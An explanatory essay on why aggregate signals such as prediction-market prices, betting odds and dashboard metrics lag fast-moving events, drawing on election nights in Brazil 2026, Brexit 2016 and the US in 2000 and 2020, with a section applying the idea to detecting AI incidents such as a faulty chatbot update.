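# Why aggregate signals lag behind fast-moving events, and what this means for detecting AI incidents

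## What an aggregate signal is and how its delay is measured

An aggregate signal is one figure that combines many observations or opinions. Examples include a share price, the odds on an election, a stock market index and the average error rate on a company's dashboard. People watch such figures because one number is quicker to read than everything it combines. During fast events, the number often changes well after the evidence does, so people who rely on it find out late what is happening.

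Prediction markets lagged behind the vote count in Brazil's presidential runoff of 25 October 2026. These markets are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out according to an event's outcome. At 19:08 that evening, prices on two large ones, Kalshi and Polymarket, still implied a probability below 0.5 for Lula, the eventual winner. Coelho (2026), in *Reading the Count*, later fed the votes already public at that minute into a projection and got a probability above 0.99 for Lula. Nobody could have run that exact projection on the night, because the electoral court released the detailed records only afterwards. But the Brazilian website Arvor began publishing a coarser projection live at 19:15, and its first reading translates to a probability of 0.998. The markets reached 0.9 at 20:24.

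To measure how late that was, an analyst compares the price with an evidence benchmark, which is an estimate of what the information available at a given minute already implied. Angelini and De Angelis (2026), in *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?*, write it as q = Pr(Y = 1 | I), the probability that the outcome Y happens given I, all the information public at that moment. Nobody observes q directly, so an analyst has to approximate it with a model. The lag is the time between the benchmark passing a threshold and the aggregate signal passing the same threshold. With Arvor's projection as the benchmark and a threshold of 0.9, the markets lagged by 69 minutes.

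### Reading a probability from a price

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if Lula wins and nothing if he loses, and it trades at 78 cents. A trader who thinks Lula's chance of winning is q expects the contract to pay q dollars on average, so buying looks profitable if q is above 0.78 and selling looks profitable if it is below. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it until the two balance. This is why people read the price as a 78% chance that Lula wins, called the contract's implied probability.

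Betting odds are another way to write the same information. Decimal odds give the total payout per pound staked, so the implied probability is one divided by the odds. IBTimes UK's *EU referendum* converted odds of 1.06 on a Remain vote into a 94% probability this way, and odds of 1.54 into 65%.

A bookmaker sets the odds, is a party to every bet and pays the winners. A betting exchange only brings customers together, and Britain's Gambling Commission classes it as an intermediary that takes no part in the bet. One customer (the "backer") bets that something will happen and another (the "layer") bets that it won't, so the odds come from the customers. The exchange earns a commission.

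A bookmaker builds its profit margin into the odds. Ladbrokes offered 1/12 on Remain and 6/1 on Leave just after the polls closed in the Brexit referendum, according to Alliance News' *EU referendum night was biggest ever betting event for Ladbrokes*. Those odds convert to probabilities of 12/13 and 1/7, or 0.923 and 0.143, which add up to 1.066. The probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot sum to more than one, so the surplus is the margin. Dividing each figure by 1.066 gives a more usable estimate of 0.866 for Remain and 0.134 for Leave.

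Even on an exchange, price can differ from probability. Fees are the simplest cause. Kalshi charges a customer who accepts a standing offer 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price. At 78 cents the fee is 1.2 cents, so a buyer must think the chance is above 79.2% and a seller must think it is below 76.8%. Someone whose estimate shifts within that range has no reason to trade, and the price doesn't move. Traders also lock up their money until the official result, and they run some risk that the loser contests it. Coelho notes that such costs matter once a price is above about 0.95, but cannot explain a price of 0.70 to 0.73 at 19:30, when the live projection was at 0.998. A threshold of 0.99 is therefore less reliable than one of 0.9 for measuring delay.

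When traders disagree, a market's price may differ from their average belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, modeled traders who care only about expected profit and each stake a fixed budget. In that model, a price of 0.78 means that 78% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is higher than 0.78, and 22% to people who think it is lower. The price doesn't show how much higher or lower their estimates are. The average belief could be anywhere from about 0.61, if the optimists' estimates are barely above 0.78 and the pessimists' are zero, to about 0.95, if the optimists are certain and the pessimists' estimates are barely below 0.78. For any price B, the bounds are B² and 2B − B².

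Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that Manski had picked the most extreme case, since real traders dislike risk and seldom bet everything they have. Under logarithmic utility, a standard model of risk aversion, each trader's stake grows in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, and the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other models, the price and the average belief typically differed by less than a percentage point when beliefs were moderately spread. The dispute matters little for the night of the Brazilian election. At a price of 0.72, Manski's upper bound on the average belief is 0.92, so under either model the average trader gave Lula a far lower probability than Arvor's projection did.

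Traders' beliefs may themselves be inaccurate. A market is calibrated if contracts priced at 78 cents pay out about 78% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, checked this on 353 million trades and found that prices in political markets are too close to 50 cents. A political contract priced at 70 cents a week before it resolves has roughly an 83% chance of paying out. Prices compressed this way cross 0.9 late even if traders absorb all news immediately.

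### Indexes and dashboard metrics

A market index is a weighted average of the prices of a fixed list of shares, expressed in points rather than as a probability. It usually uses each share's latest traded price. If some shares have not yet traded that morning, the average includes their closing prices from yesterday, so the published level mixes two days. A stale input is an old value that is still treated as current. The natural benchmark for an index is the level it would have if every price were up to date.

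A dashboard metric summarizes the activity of a computer service, much as an index summarizes share prices. It might be the percentage of requests that failed, the average response time or the average user rating, normally across the whole service and over a set period. Suppose 1% of a service's requests fail. One stream (a separately monitored part of the activity, such as one server pool or user group) carries 2% of the traffic, and its failure rate jumps to 30%. The overall rate rises from 1% to 1.58%. If the dashboard shows an average over the past 24 hours and traffic is even, the figure has risen by only about 0.02 percentage points an hour after the fault began, which is too little to notice on the chart. Lag is defined the same way as for an index, with the threshold in the metric's own units.

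### Late, too little, or the wrong way

A price well below the benchmark at 19:30 may be late, in which case it will make the whole move an hour later. Or it may have moved immediately, but only part of the way.

Angelini and De Angelis found the second pattern in basketball. They matched minute-by-minute Kalshi prices for 1,438 NBA games with the play-by-play record and estimated each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price and the state of play. Prices reacted quickly and in the right direction, but when the estimate moved within a minute, the price moved only about 64% as far in that minute. The shortfall predicted further price drift over the next several minutes.

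A threshold alone cannot distinguish an incomplete first response from a late one. Suppose the benchmark jumps from 0.60 to 0.95 and the price immediately covers 64% of the distance, reaching 0.82. If the price crosses the 0.9 threshold some minutes later, the record shows a lag even though traders reacted immediately. Telling the two apart requires the size of the first response as well as the crossing time. This matters in practice because a faster feed helps with a figure that arrives late but does little for one that regularly moves too little at first.

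A signal can also move quickly in the wrong direction. In Peru's runoff of 7 June 2026, the price for Keiko Fujimori fell to 0.26 early the next day, with 46% of the vote counted. She led the count by about five points, and a projection by department gave her 0.74. Traders were probably anticipating late votes for her opponent, Roberto Sánchez, who later took the lead for a while. Fujimori won with 50.1%. Measuring the lag from the moment the benchmark favoured her would make those traders look slow, when they had moved early and too far. The margin was also so thin that 0.26 was not an absurd price, and calling it an error depends on trusting the benchmark as well as on knowing who won.

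### Two measures of lag

The time to a threshold is the easier measure to compute. Coelho takes the first minute from which a probability stays above 0.9 or 0.99, so a brief spike does not count. Arvor's projection stayed above both thresholds from its first reading at 19:15. Kalshi's price did so from 20:24 and 21:00 respectively, so it lagged the projection by 69 minutes at the 0.9 threshold and 105 minutes at 0.99. A reported lag therefore means little unless the threshold is also given.

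Auld and Linton (2017), in *The behaviour of betting and currency markets on the night of the EU referendum*, used the average horizontal distance between two probability curves, the benchmark and the price, plotted with time along the bottom. The gap at any height, say 0.7, is the number of minutes between the benchmark reaching it and the price reaching it, and these gaps are averaged over all heights. If the benchmark passes 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at minutes 10, 15 and 20, and the price passes them at minutes 20, 45 and 80, the gaps are 10, 30 and 60 minutes and the average is about 33.

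This makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary threshold but hides where the delay occurred. The figure of 33 in the example does not show that the price kept fairly close at first and fell far behind near certainty. The measure also works best on curves that mostly rise. If a price climbs past 0.7, drops below it and climbs past it again, the analyst must decide which crossing to use. Auld and Linton's working paper put the delay on Brexit night at 113 minutes for the betting exchange Betfair and 185 for the pound, though Auld later put both at around three hours.

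### The four moments of an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or creates a serious risk of it. Its timeline has four moments: when it starts, when it first leaves a trace in the data, when people recognise it, and when someone reports it publicly.

Suppose a company updates a chatbot at 9:00 on Monday morning, and the new version gives wrong medicine doses in one language. The incident starts then, and the first trace appears at 9:20, when a wrong answer enters the logs. Recognition comes on Wednesday, when an engineer reads a few complaints, tries the prompts and realizes that the update is at fault. The company publishes an account of the incident the following week. Throughout, the average user rating may hardly move, because that language makes up a small share of the traffic.

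The gaps between these moments have different causes. How soon a trace appears depends on what the company records, and the time from recognition to publication depends on decisions by managers and lawyers. The time from first trace to recognition is most like the lag on an election night, because the evidence exists but nobody has yet drawn the conclusion. Detection delay, the time from the start of a real change to the first alert about it, only partly overlaps with this period, since an alert can fire on Monday afternoon and go unread until Wednesday. The moments can also come in a different order, as when users post about a fault before the company notices it.

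Detecting an incident is harder than calling an election because a company watching its dashboard does not know whether anything is happening. On most days nothing is, whereas on election night everybody knows that a result is coming and roughly when.

### Why hindsight flatters the benchmark

Someone who builds a benchmark afterwards has data and knowledge that nobody had at the time, and this inflates the measured lag. In the Brazilian case, the same market prices give different lags depending on the benchmark. Coelho's detailed projection needs an assumption about how large its errors might be. With the errors of the 2022 runoff, it passes 0.9 at 17:08, more than three hours before the markets, but those errors proved too small for 2026. With errors from the 2018 runoff, it passes 0.9 at 19:56, and the lag shrinks to 28 minutes. A simple method that applies each state's current vote share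 to its uncounted votes passes 0.9 at 20:36, twelve minutes after the markets.

Auld and Linton tried to guard against this by calibrating their model with earlier elections and polls published before the count. Their main version gave Leave a 95% chance of winning after 16 of 382 areas had declared. A forecast that The Guardian carried live on the night, after five results, gave Remain a 48% chance of winning and put its vote share between 42.7% and 56.8%. The two forecasts used different numbers of results and do not contradict each other, but the width of that range suggests how uncertain the outcome looked to people forecasting without knowing it.

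A projection published at the time, like Arvor's, is a fairer standard, but singling it out still takes hindsight. At 19:15 a trader had little reason to bet on a projection from a small website that had posted its code that afternoon.

This problem is worse with AI incidents, because an investigator who already knows the fault can search the logs and find the first bad answer within minutes. At the time, that answer was one of many in the logs, some of which looked just as odd but meant nothing. The first trace marks the earliest moment anyone could have noticed the fault. A fair benchmark uses a rule written beforehand and measures when it would have raised an alert and how many false alarms (alerts raised when nothing had changed) it would have produced on quiet days.

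## The Brexit referendum night of 2016

On 23 June 2016 the United Kingdom voted on whether to leave the European Union. Each of 382 voting areas counted its own ballots and announced its result when ready, so the outcome became public over several hours. Little else happened overnight that could have moved the pound or the betting odds. That makes the night unusually good for measuring lag, because an analyst knows what news arrived and when.

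### From the close of polls to the BBC's projection

Voting ended at 10 p.m. Britain had no official exit poll that night, though The Conversation reported that hedge funds had commissioned private ones. Two minutes after the close, the polling company YouGov published a survey of how people had voted that day, which put Remain at 51.6% and Leave at 48.4%. Nigel Farage, then leader of the anti-EU party UKIP, had already conceded defeat. The pound rose, and customers of the betting exchange Betfair gave Remain a 93.5% chance, according to PoliticalBetting's *Remember this from June 23/24 2016* (2018).

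Forecasters had been much less sure. *Final combined EU Referendum forecast* (Fisher and Shorrocks, 2016) gave Remain 66.5% on the eve of the vote. Forecast UK's *EU Referendum* (2016), published on polling day, gave Leave 51.25% and described the race as too close to call.

Gibraltar announced first, at 11:36 p.m., and voted overwhelmingly for Remain, as expected. Around midnight, Remain won Newcastle by less than projected for a city of its kind, and Leave won Sunderland by more than projected. The pound fell as soon as Sunderland declared (*Cyber-Risks in Paper Voting*, 2019), but Betfair's customers still made Remain a strong favourite. By 1:17 a.m., ten areas had reported. Leave had beaten expectations in eight, and its average share across the ten was 3.2 points higher than expected, according to *Was there a bubble for Remain* (Auld, 2024). The same gap nationwide would have raised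 Leave's share from YouGov's 48.4% to 51.6%.

Leave became the Betfair favourite just after 3 a.m. Remain regained the lead when the first London results came in, then lost it as gamblers realised that London would not be enough. At 3:30, John Rentoul of The Independent wrote in *EU referendum: it is looking like a Leave victory* (2016) that the political scientist Chris Hanretty, Michael Thrasher of Sky News and the bank JP Morgan were already predicting a Leave win. The BBC projected a Leave victory at 4:39. Leave won with 51.9% of the vote, and the pound fell to its lowest level since 1985.

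### What each result should have looked like

Sunderland leaned towards Leave, so to learn anything from a Leave win there, a trader needed to know how large the win would be if the country were evenly split. Analysts normally compare a result with the same area's vote at the previous election, but the only earlier referendum on Europe was in 1975 and used different counting areas.

Hanretty had published a substitute in *The EU referendum* on 7 June. He used British Election Study responses from May 2015 to estimate each area's support for Leave and Remain from its population and region. National opinion had moved since then, so he added seven points to Leave and took four from Remain in every area to match current polls. On these figures, Leave would win Sunderland 53–47 if the national vote were tied. His 90% range for Sunderland ran from a 14-point Leave lead to a one-point Remain lead.

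Traders could easily have seen these numbers. City A.M., a London financial newspaper, printed the expected vote in every area before the count. At 11:18 p.m. The Guardian used Hanretty's figure for Sunderland to interpret a rumour from the count there, which wrongly suggested a comfortable Remain victory. The BBC had its own expectations, built from more than 61,000 YouGov interviews. The day before the vote, Curtice and Fisher (2016) explained in *How the BBC will be benchmarking the results on EU referendum night* that if one side consistently beat these expectations across a range of areas, this would be "a strong signal" that it would win.

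The political scientist Richard Rose, in UK in Changing Europe's *What to watch for on referendum night* (2016), told viewers that a representative sample of the country would take 75 or more results. Waiting for that many makes sense for someone adding up raw votes, because the first areas to report may be unlike the rest. Comparing each area's result with the one expected there removes much of this problem, so a dozen results can be informative.

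### How Auld and Linton's model works

The economists Tom Auld and Oliver Linton used this comparison to calculate a running probability of a Leave win. They first shifted all of Hanretty's expectations by the same amount so that the national Leave share matched YouGov's figure of 48.38%. They gave that figure a deliberately cautious standard deviation of five points, although final-week polls in the previous six general elections had typically missed the Conservative share by only 2.66 points. With these assumptions, Leave had a better than one in three chance before any results came in.

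The model then needs a rule for how far a surprise in one area should change expectations elsewhere. Suppose Leave does five points better than expected in Sunderland. Part of the surprise may be local. The rest may come from a national error, where the polls underestimated Leave everywhere, and then Leave will also beat expectations in the areas still counting. Auld and Linton estimated the split from past general elections, in which the typical national error was 2.66 points and the typical local error was 4.18. Squaring both gives variances, and the national share of the total is 2.66² / (2.66² + 4.18²) = 0.288. This is also the correlation between the errors of any two areas.

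After each declaration, the model uses Bayes' rule to revise the expected result in every remaining area, giving more weight to national errors that would have made the observed results likely. It then simulates the rest of the count many times and records how often Leave wins more than half the vote. The model handles turnout in a similar way, but this made little difference.

The economists used records from the Press Association, the Electoral Commission and Bloomberg to find the second at which each result became public. Betfair supplied data on 182,534 trades, also timed to the second, which were worth £51 million over seven hours. The economists tracked the pound using 88,246 trades in sterling futures, which are contracts to exchange pounds for dollars at a later date. They converted the pound's price into a probability by assuming that it would be worth about $1.50 after a Remain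 win and $1.345 after a Leave win, and that prices in between reflected the odds.

The model reached a 95% probability of Leave between 1:32 and 1:45 a.m., after 13 to 16 results, and 99% between 1:45 and 2:05, after 19 to 34 results. The earlier time in each range comes from a version that allows for more extreme errors. When restarted with a 25% chance of Leave before the first result, the model passed 95% at 1:15.

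### Ten surprises, counted two ways

A simplified calculation illustrates why the correlation matters so much. The paper's full model, unlike this calculation, gives every area its own size and uncertainty.

Take an expected Leave share of 48.38% and a national error with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Leave wins only if the polls have underestimated it by more than 1.62 points, which has a probability of 25%. Now ten areas of equal size report, and Leave is on average 3.2 points above expectation. The local errors in those ten areas partly cancel out, but the national error does not. If n is the number of results and ρ the correlation between areas' errors, the fraction of the average surprise that a trader should apply to the whole country is

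w = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.288, w is 0.80. Leave's expected national share rises by 0.80 × 3.2, or about 2.6 points, to 50.95%. The uncertainty shrinks from 2.4 points to 2.4 × √(1 − w), or 1.07 points, so Leave's chance of winning rises to 81%. With ρ = 0.02, w is only 0.17, so the expected share barely moves and the chance rises to 31%.

| Correlation between areas' errors | Expected national Leave share | Remaining uncertainty (points) | Chance of a Leave win |
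|---|---|---|---|
| 0.288 (general elections) | 50.95% | 1.07 | 81% |
| 0.18 (Auld and Linton's lowest plausible value) | 50.58% | 1.34 | 67% |
| 0.02 | 48.92% | 2.19 | 31% |
| 0 | 48.38% | 2.40 | 25% |

The market behaved as if the correlation were close to zero. Auld and Linton had to set it to about 0.02 to make their model as slow as Betfair, and below 0.01 to make it as slow as the pound. In the simplified version, a correlation of 0.02 implies that a typical area misses its expected result by 17 points for local reasons alone. Hanretty's 90% ranges were only eight to ten points wide, which corresponds to a typical miss of about three points.

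Traders seem to have treated correlated evidence as independent, reading each surprise as news about one place and barely changing their expectations for the remaining areas. The same error makes people too confident in the polls before the count. If eleven polls had independent errors of three points each, their average would typically be off by only 0.9 points. But real polls share mistakes, such as reaching too few voters of one kind, and averaging does not remove those.

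### When the markets caught up

In the original paper, Betfair's price implied a 99% chance of a Leave win at 4:21 a.m., more than two hours after the model did, and the pound took even longer. The average delays were 113 minutes for Betfair and 185 minutes for the pound.

The University of Cambridge gave the press rounder times, about 3 a.m. for the betting market and about 4 a.m. for the currency. The 3 a.m. figure marks a lower threshold, an implied probability of 91% for Leave rather than 99%. The university said the odds on Leave had by then gone from 10 to 1 against to 1 to 10.

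The apparent one-hour gap between the two markets suggested a trade that would make money whichever side won. If the pound is at $1.443 while Betfair gives Remain only a 5% chance, a trader can sell one pound and spend about 0.8 cents on contracts that pay 15.4 cents if Remain wins. If Leave wins, the pound drops to $1.345, so the trader gains 9.8 cents on the pound and the contracts expire worthless. If Remain wins, the pound rises to $1.499, so the trader loses 5.6 cents on the pound but receives 15.4 cents from the contracts. After subtracting the price of the contracts, the profit is about nine cents in both cases. Auld and Linton reported that trades available at around 4 a.m. would have made roughly that much, an unleveraged return of up to 7% in about two hours.

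These comparisons between the two markets have not held up. The later estimate of about three hours for both follows a correction that Auld and Linton published in 2023. The times on the Betfair data appear to have been an hour too early. PoliticalBetting's account supports this, because if Leave first became the favourite just after 3 a.m. and then lost the lead again, Betfair cannot have settled at 91% by 3 a.m. Adding an hour removes the conflict and raises Betfair's average delay from 113 minutes to 173, close to the pound's 185. It also moves the 99% crossing to about 5:21 a.m., after the BBC's projection, although such a high threshold is unreliable.

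Auld (2022), in *Betting and financial markets are cointegrated on election night*, found that betting prices led the pound by only minutes to tens of minutes. He still describes a trading strategy that would have profited from the difference, but most of the nine cents probably came from comparing prices an hour apart. The main finding is now stronger because Betfair was slower than the original paper reported. The correlation for both markets is now between zero and 0.01.

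### How far to trust the model

To guard against hindsight, Auld and Linton used only inputs that were public before the count and tested how much their choices mattered. Raising the initial uncertainty from 5 to 5.3 points made the model reach 95% one result later. Lowering the correlation to 0.18 delayed that point until 2:05 a.m., after 35 results. With the lower correlation, the model still reached 99% about an hour and a half before Betfair on the original clock.

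All these tests use the same model structure, which favours an early answer because it assumes the same correlation between every pair of areas. A surprise in Newcastle is therefore as informative about Cornwall as about Sunderland, a few miles away. Real voters can also shift by region. Two of the first surprises came from neighbouring cities in the north-east of England, so a careful trader might have suspected that the shift was regional and that London would outweigh it. Betfair's odds briefly favoured Remain again after the first London results, which suggests that some gamblers reasoned this way. A model that allowed for regional errors would probably have taken longer to reach 95%, though it would have had more than 30 results by 2 a.m.

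Hanretty wrote in his guide that people would probably have a good idea of the result once Lancaster reported, at an estimated 3:30 a.m., and he doubted that the BBC would call it before 5. Rentoul reported that at 3:30 the BBC still thought it too early to predict the outcome and said only that Leave had the better chance, although three other forecasters were already predicting a Leave win. These forecasts support the view that prices were late, but they suggest only that a Leave win was likely at 3:30, not that it was nearly certain at 1:45.

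Wu, Wheatley and Sornette reached a similar conclusion by another method in *The British Pound on Brexit night*, a 2017 working paper. They fitted a straight line to the results announced so far, plotting each area's actual Leave share against its expected share, and used the line to predict the remaining areas. They found that the first 20 results were enough to forecast a Leave win with high confidence.

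One of Auld and Linton's two objections was that the working paper's formula appeared to treat errors in a fitted line's slope and intercept as unrelated. When few points determine the line, an estimate that is too high for one is almost always too low for the other. By Auld and Linton's own equations, the formula left out a negative term, which would have made the forecast too uncertain rather than too confident. Wu and colleagues replied in the published version that the formula was a misprint and that their code had been correct.

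The other objection, that fewer than 20 results may give false confidence, is harder to answer. The standard error formulas for such a line are reliable only with many data points or well-behaved errors. Auld and Linton therefore started from a prior based on past elections, which allows a sensible estimate after one result or none. However, the estimate then depends on the prior. Both studies found that the pound adjusted hours late, but they used the same vote count and similar expectations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

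### Disbelief, thin trading or risk

Auld and Linton concluded that traders and gamblers "simply could not believe" that the country was voting to leave. Wu and colleagues likewise blamed confirmation bias and herding. Both teams inferred disbelief from prices that no reasonable prior seemed to explain, without observing what traders thought.

If traders were overconfident in the polls, they would have started with too low a probability of Leave, and this alone would have slowed the market considerably. Auld puts the chance of Leave at around 10% shortly after the polls closed. (The 25% in the original paper averaged trades from 10.7% to 37.5%, and if the clock was an hour out, some of them came after the first surprises.) With an expected Leave share of 48.38%, a 10% chance implies that traders thought the polls' typical error was only about 1.3 points, half the general election figure.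 If local errors are the same as in the 81% case above, ten results averaging 3.2 points above expectation raise the probability of Leave from 10% to 53%. Even a trader who started at 10% should therefore have thought the race about even by 1:17.

Thin overnight trading is a weaker explanation for the lag. It contributed to sterling's sudden crash that October, but on referendum night Betfair handled about seven trades a second and about $5.5 billion changed hands in sterling futures. Hedge funds had also prepared for the night with private exit polls. Still, a busy market can lack traders who are comparing results with a table of expected results, and trading volume does not show how many were doing so.

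Fear of risk could have either hastened or delayed the pound's fall. If investors demand compensation for holding a currency that might collapse, the pound should fall early, which is the opposite of what happened. Auld's 2022 study also found no sign of such compensation in prices that night. But traders who expected Leave to win may have hesitated to bet heavily on it, since selling the pound at 2 a.m. would have been costly if they were wrong. Auld and Linton answered that these traders could have hedged on Betfair and locked in a profit. The correction made that answer much weaker, because a trader cannot hedge cheaply in one market against an error that both markets share.

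Disbelief, which began with too much trust in the polls, remains the best supported explanation, and caution about large bets may have prolonged it. Wu and colleagues attributed part of the failure to the referendum's novelty. On the night of the US election that November, the Mexican peso followed their model more closely. Auld likewise expected traders to be better prepared for a second referendum. But novelty cannot be the whole explanation, because prediction markets were late again in Brazil ten years later.

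## US election nights: quick signals that were wrong in 2000 and 2020, and right in 2024

Traders on Brexit night reacted too slowly, but fast signals can also mislead. In 2000, American television networks announced the winner of Florida too early twice in one night. In 2020, gamblers made Donald Trump a strong favourite a few hours into the count, but he lost. In 2024, they moved towards him quickly again, and he won.

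### Two calls in Florida

The presidential election of 7 November 2000 was decided in Florida, which George W. Bush eventually won by 537 votes out of almost six million. American news organisations "call" a state before the official results are in. Their analysts combine exit polls, early returns and past voting patterns, and make the call once they judge that one candidate is almost certain to win.

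Most of Florida's polling places closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, and NBC called the state for Al Gore 49 minutes later. The other networks soon did the same, then withdrew the call about two hours later. Fox News called Florida, and with it the presidency, for Bush at 2:16 a.m., according to Democracy Now!'s *Networks Initiate Mass Probe of Election* (2000). The other networks followed within minutes. Most of the times below come from Shepard's *How They Blew It* (2001) and testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001).

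| Organisation | Called Florida for Gore | Withdrew that call | Called Florida for Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC | 7:49 p.m. | after 10:16 p.m. | within minutes of Fox |
| CBS | 7:50 p.m. | 9:54 p.m. | within minutes of Fox |
| Voter News Service | 7:52 p.m. | 10:16 p.m. | never |
| Fox News | 7:52 p.m. | before 10:16 p.m. | 2:16 a.m. |
| Associated Press | 7:53 p.m. | 10:00 p.m. | never |
| CNN | 7:55 p.m. | before 10:16 p.m. | within minutes of Fox |
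| ABC | 8:02 p.m. | about 10:00 p.m. | 2:20 a.m. |

### How the call for Gore went wrong

Everyone in the table relied on Voter News Service (VNS). The five networks and the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, jointly owned it to share the cost of election data. VNS interviewed voters as they left polling places, collected vote counts from sample precincts and from every county, and fed the results into statistical models. The networks had their own "decision desks" of analysts who decided when to call a state, with CBS and CNN sharing one, but all the desks received the same figures at the same time.

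At about 7:45 p.m. the exit poll, taken in 45 Florida precincts, had Gore ahead by 6.6 points. After adding votes from the first sample precincts, the model estimated his lead at 5.4 points and his chance of winning at more than 99.5%. The status on VNS's screen changed to "Call".

Several errors combined to produce this false certainty, and VNS's director testified that no single one would have been enough. The exit poll overstated Gore's support. VNS normally caught such errors by comparing the poll with actual votes from the same precincts, but the first precincts to report were atypical and made it look as if the poll had understated his lead. VNS also underestimated the number of postal votes in Florida, which favoured Bush. The model used the 1998 election for governor as its baseline, and would not have supported a call if it had used the 1996 presidential election instead.

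Christopher Achen, a political scientist working for ABC, had spent four days studying an earlier VNS failure in a 1996 New Hampshire Senate race. He put Gore's chance of winning Florida at about 85%, and he and at least two colleagues advised against calling the state. ABC called it anyway after its competitors did.

Paul Biemer, a statistician whose institute reviewed VNS's methods, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the screens left out some sources of error. He also criticised the decision rule for ignoring the continual flow of new data. A test that produces a false call once in 200 tries will produce more false calls if analysts repeat it every few minutes.

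A typing error then prolonged the mistake. At 9:07 p.m. someone added a digit to Gore's total in Duval County, turning 4,302 votes into 43,023. Shepard attributes this to a VNS operator, while the AP blamed county officials. VNS fixed the figure by 9:38, and CBS withdrew its call at 9:54.

### The negative votes in Volusia County

Shortly after 2 a.m., VNS's figures showed Bush about 50,000 votes ahead with about 180,000 left to count. Ignoring minor candidates, a candidate trailing by L votes with R left to count needs a share of ½ + L/(2R) of the remaining votes to tie. Gore therefore needed 63.9%, so a Bush victory looked safe.

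Both inputs were wrong. In *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call*, the journalism professor Philip Meyer traced one error to Precinct 216 in Volusia County, where 412 people had voted. A faulty memory card gave Bush 2,813 votes and Gore minus 16,022. The true figures were 22 and 193, so the card added about 19,000 votes to Bush's lead. VNS had also underestimated turnout, and calculated that 180,000 votes remained when there were about 360,000.

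| Figures used | Bush's lead | Votes remaining | Share Gore needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNS's figures | 50,000 | 180,000 | 63.9% |
| Only Volusia corrected | 30,000 | 180,000 | 58.3% |
| Only remaining votes corrected | 50,000 | 360,000 | 56.9% |
| Both corrected | 30,000 | 360,000 | 54.2% |

Meyer blames the computer fault and the failure to report it in time, but by this calculation the undercount of remaining votes mattered slightly more. Many of those votes were in Broward and Palm Beach, two heavily Democratic counties, so Gore could plausibly have won 54% of them.

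Volusia's elections supervisor had found the error at 1:24 a.m., 52 minutes before Fox's call, but the decision desks did not know. A simple automatic check for falling vote totals could have alerted them sooner. A candidate's running total should fall only when officials are correcting a mistake, and Gore's had dropped by thousands.

The AP had its own vote count, gathered by about 5,000 reporters at county offices. Newspaper editors phoned to ask why it had not declared Bush the winner when every network had. The AP's count showed Bush's lead shrinking from about 45,000 shortly after 2 a.m. to less than 16,000 15 minutes later. At 3:11 a.m. the AP told editors that the outcome was still uncertain, and within minutes the lead was about 2,000. The networks eventually withdrew their call for Bush, as they had withdrawn their first call. At 4 a.m. the ABC anchor Peter Jennings said "we're not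 absolutely sure quite what to do next", the San Mateo Daily Journal reported.

### When agreement adds little evidence

A viewer who switched channels at 2:30 a.m. would have found every network naming Bush the winner, but this agreement provided little confirmation because the networks were prone to the same errors. If n estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.9, five networks would be as informative as about 1.1 independent ones.

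On Brexit night, overlooking correlation seems to have made traders react too little. In Florida, the same mistake had the opposite effect, because anyone who treated five readings of one dataset as separate findings would have become too confident.

The AP's record that night suggests how useful a second source can be. It relied on VNS for the Gore call and was wrong. By the time of the Bush call, it had a large count of its own and made the right decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Blame TV Networks for Election 'Debacle'* noted that the AP's Florida totals differed from VNS's. But the AP's count also included the Volusia error at first, because the mistake came from the county itself. The AP's main advantage was knowing that many votes remained and where they were.

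Shared data cannot fully explain the networks' calls, since VNS never called Florida for Bush either. Competition probably mattered too, although Warren Mitofsky, who ran the desk shared by CBS and CNN, said he would have made the call whatever the others did. ABC's president testified that it was hard to hold back once four competitors had named the next president, and the network decided to shield its analysts from rival broadcasts in future. If a desk makes a call because other networks have, its call adds no evidence about who won.

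ABC had also wrongly believed that the AP's count was feeding into VNS's system as a check. A CBS inquiry, summarised in CBS News' *Election Night*, recommended comparing several vote counts before making a call.

### Why early counts favoured Trump in 2020

A record 64 million Americans voted by post during the pandemic election of 2020, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to do so. States also counted in different orders. North Carolina started counting postal votes weeks before election day, but Pennsylvania had to wait until the day itself (Singh, 2022, *Evidence of Prediction Market Inefficiency From PredictIt's 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Markets*). Large cities, which lean Democratic, took longer to count than rural areas. Early totals in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin were therefore likely to overstate Trump's share of the vote.

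Suppose 60% of a state's voters go to a polling place and favour Trump by 62 to 38, while the other 40% vote by post and favour Joe Biden by 72 to 28. Biden wins the state with 51.6%. But if officials count the in-person votes first, Trump leads by 24 points when 60% of all votes have been counted. Counting more votes does not correct this lead until the count includes postal votes. Commentators, including some on Fox News, had warned of this "red mirage" before the election.

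On election night in 2020, Trump's implied probability of winning on Betfair rose from 31% at the start of the night to 50% shortly after 10 p.m. Eastern time and 79% about an hour later, according to Bloomberg's *Uninformed Gamblers Fooled Global Markets With Big Bets on Trump*. He had done well in Florida and led the early count in several Midwestern states. Gamblers, many of them British, also remembered 2016, when Trump beat the polls and those who backed the favourite on Brexit night lost. By sunrise his implied probability was below 40%, and by 9:20 a.m. Biden was as strong a favourite as Trump had been at his peak.

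### Did gamblers mislead the financial markets?

As Trump's odds rose, futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained more than 3% in just over half an hour. The Mexican peso fell 4%. PredictIt, the main American betting site, had crashed, so many traders were watching only Betfair. Liz Ann Sonders, chief investment strategist at the brokerage Charles Schwab, said Betfair had become the market's focus.

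Checking PredictIt would probably not have corrected the impression. DeHaven, Firestone and Webster (2024) found in *Minute-by-Minute* that the Democrats' implied probability on PredictIt fell from about 70% to 20% before recovering. Gamblers on both sites were watching the same misleading count, so this would have been another case of false agreement. The paper uses the latest trade as the price for each minute, so the price is out of date for any minute when the crash prevented trading.

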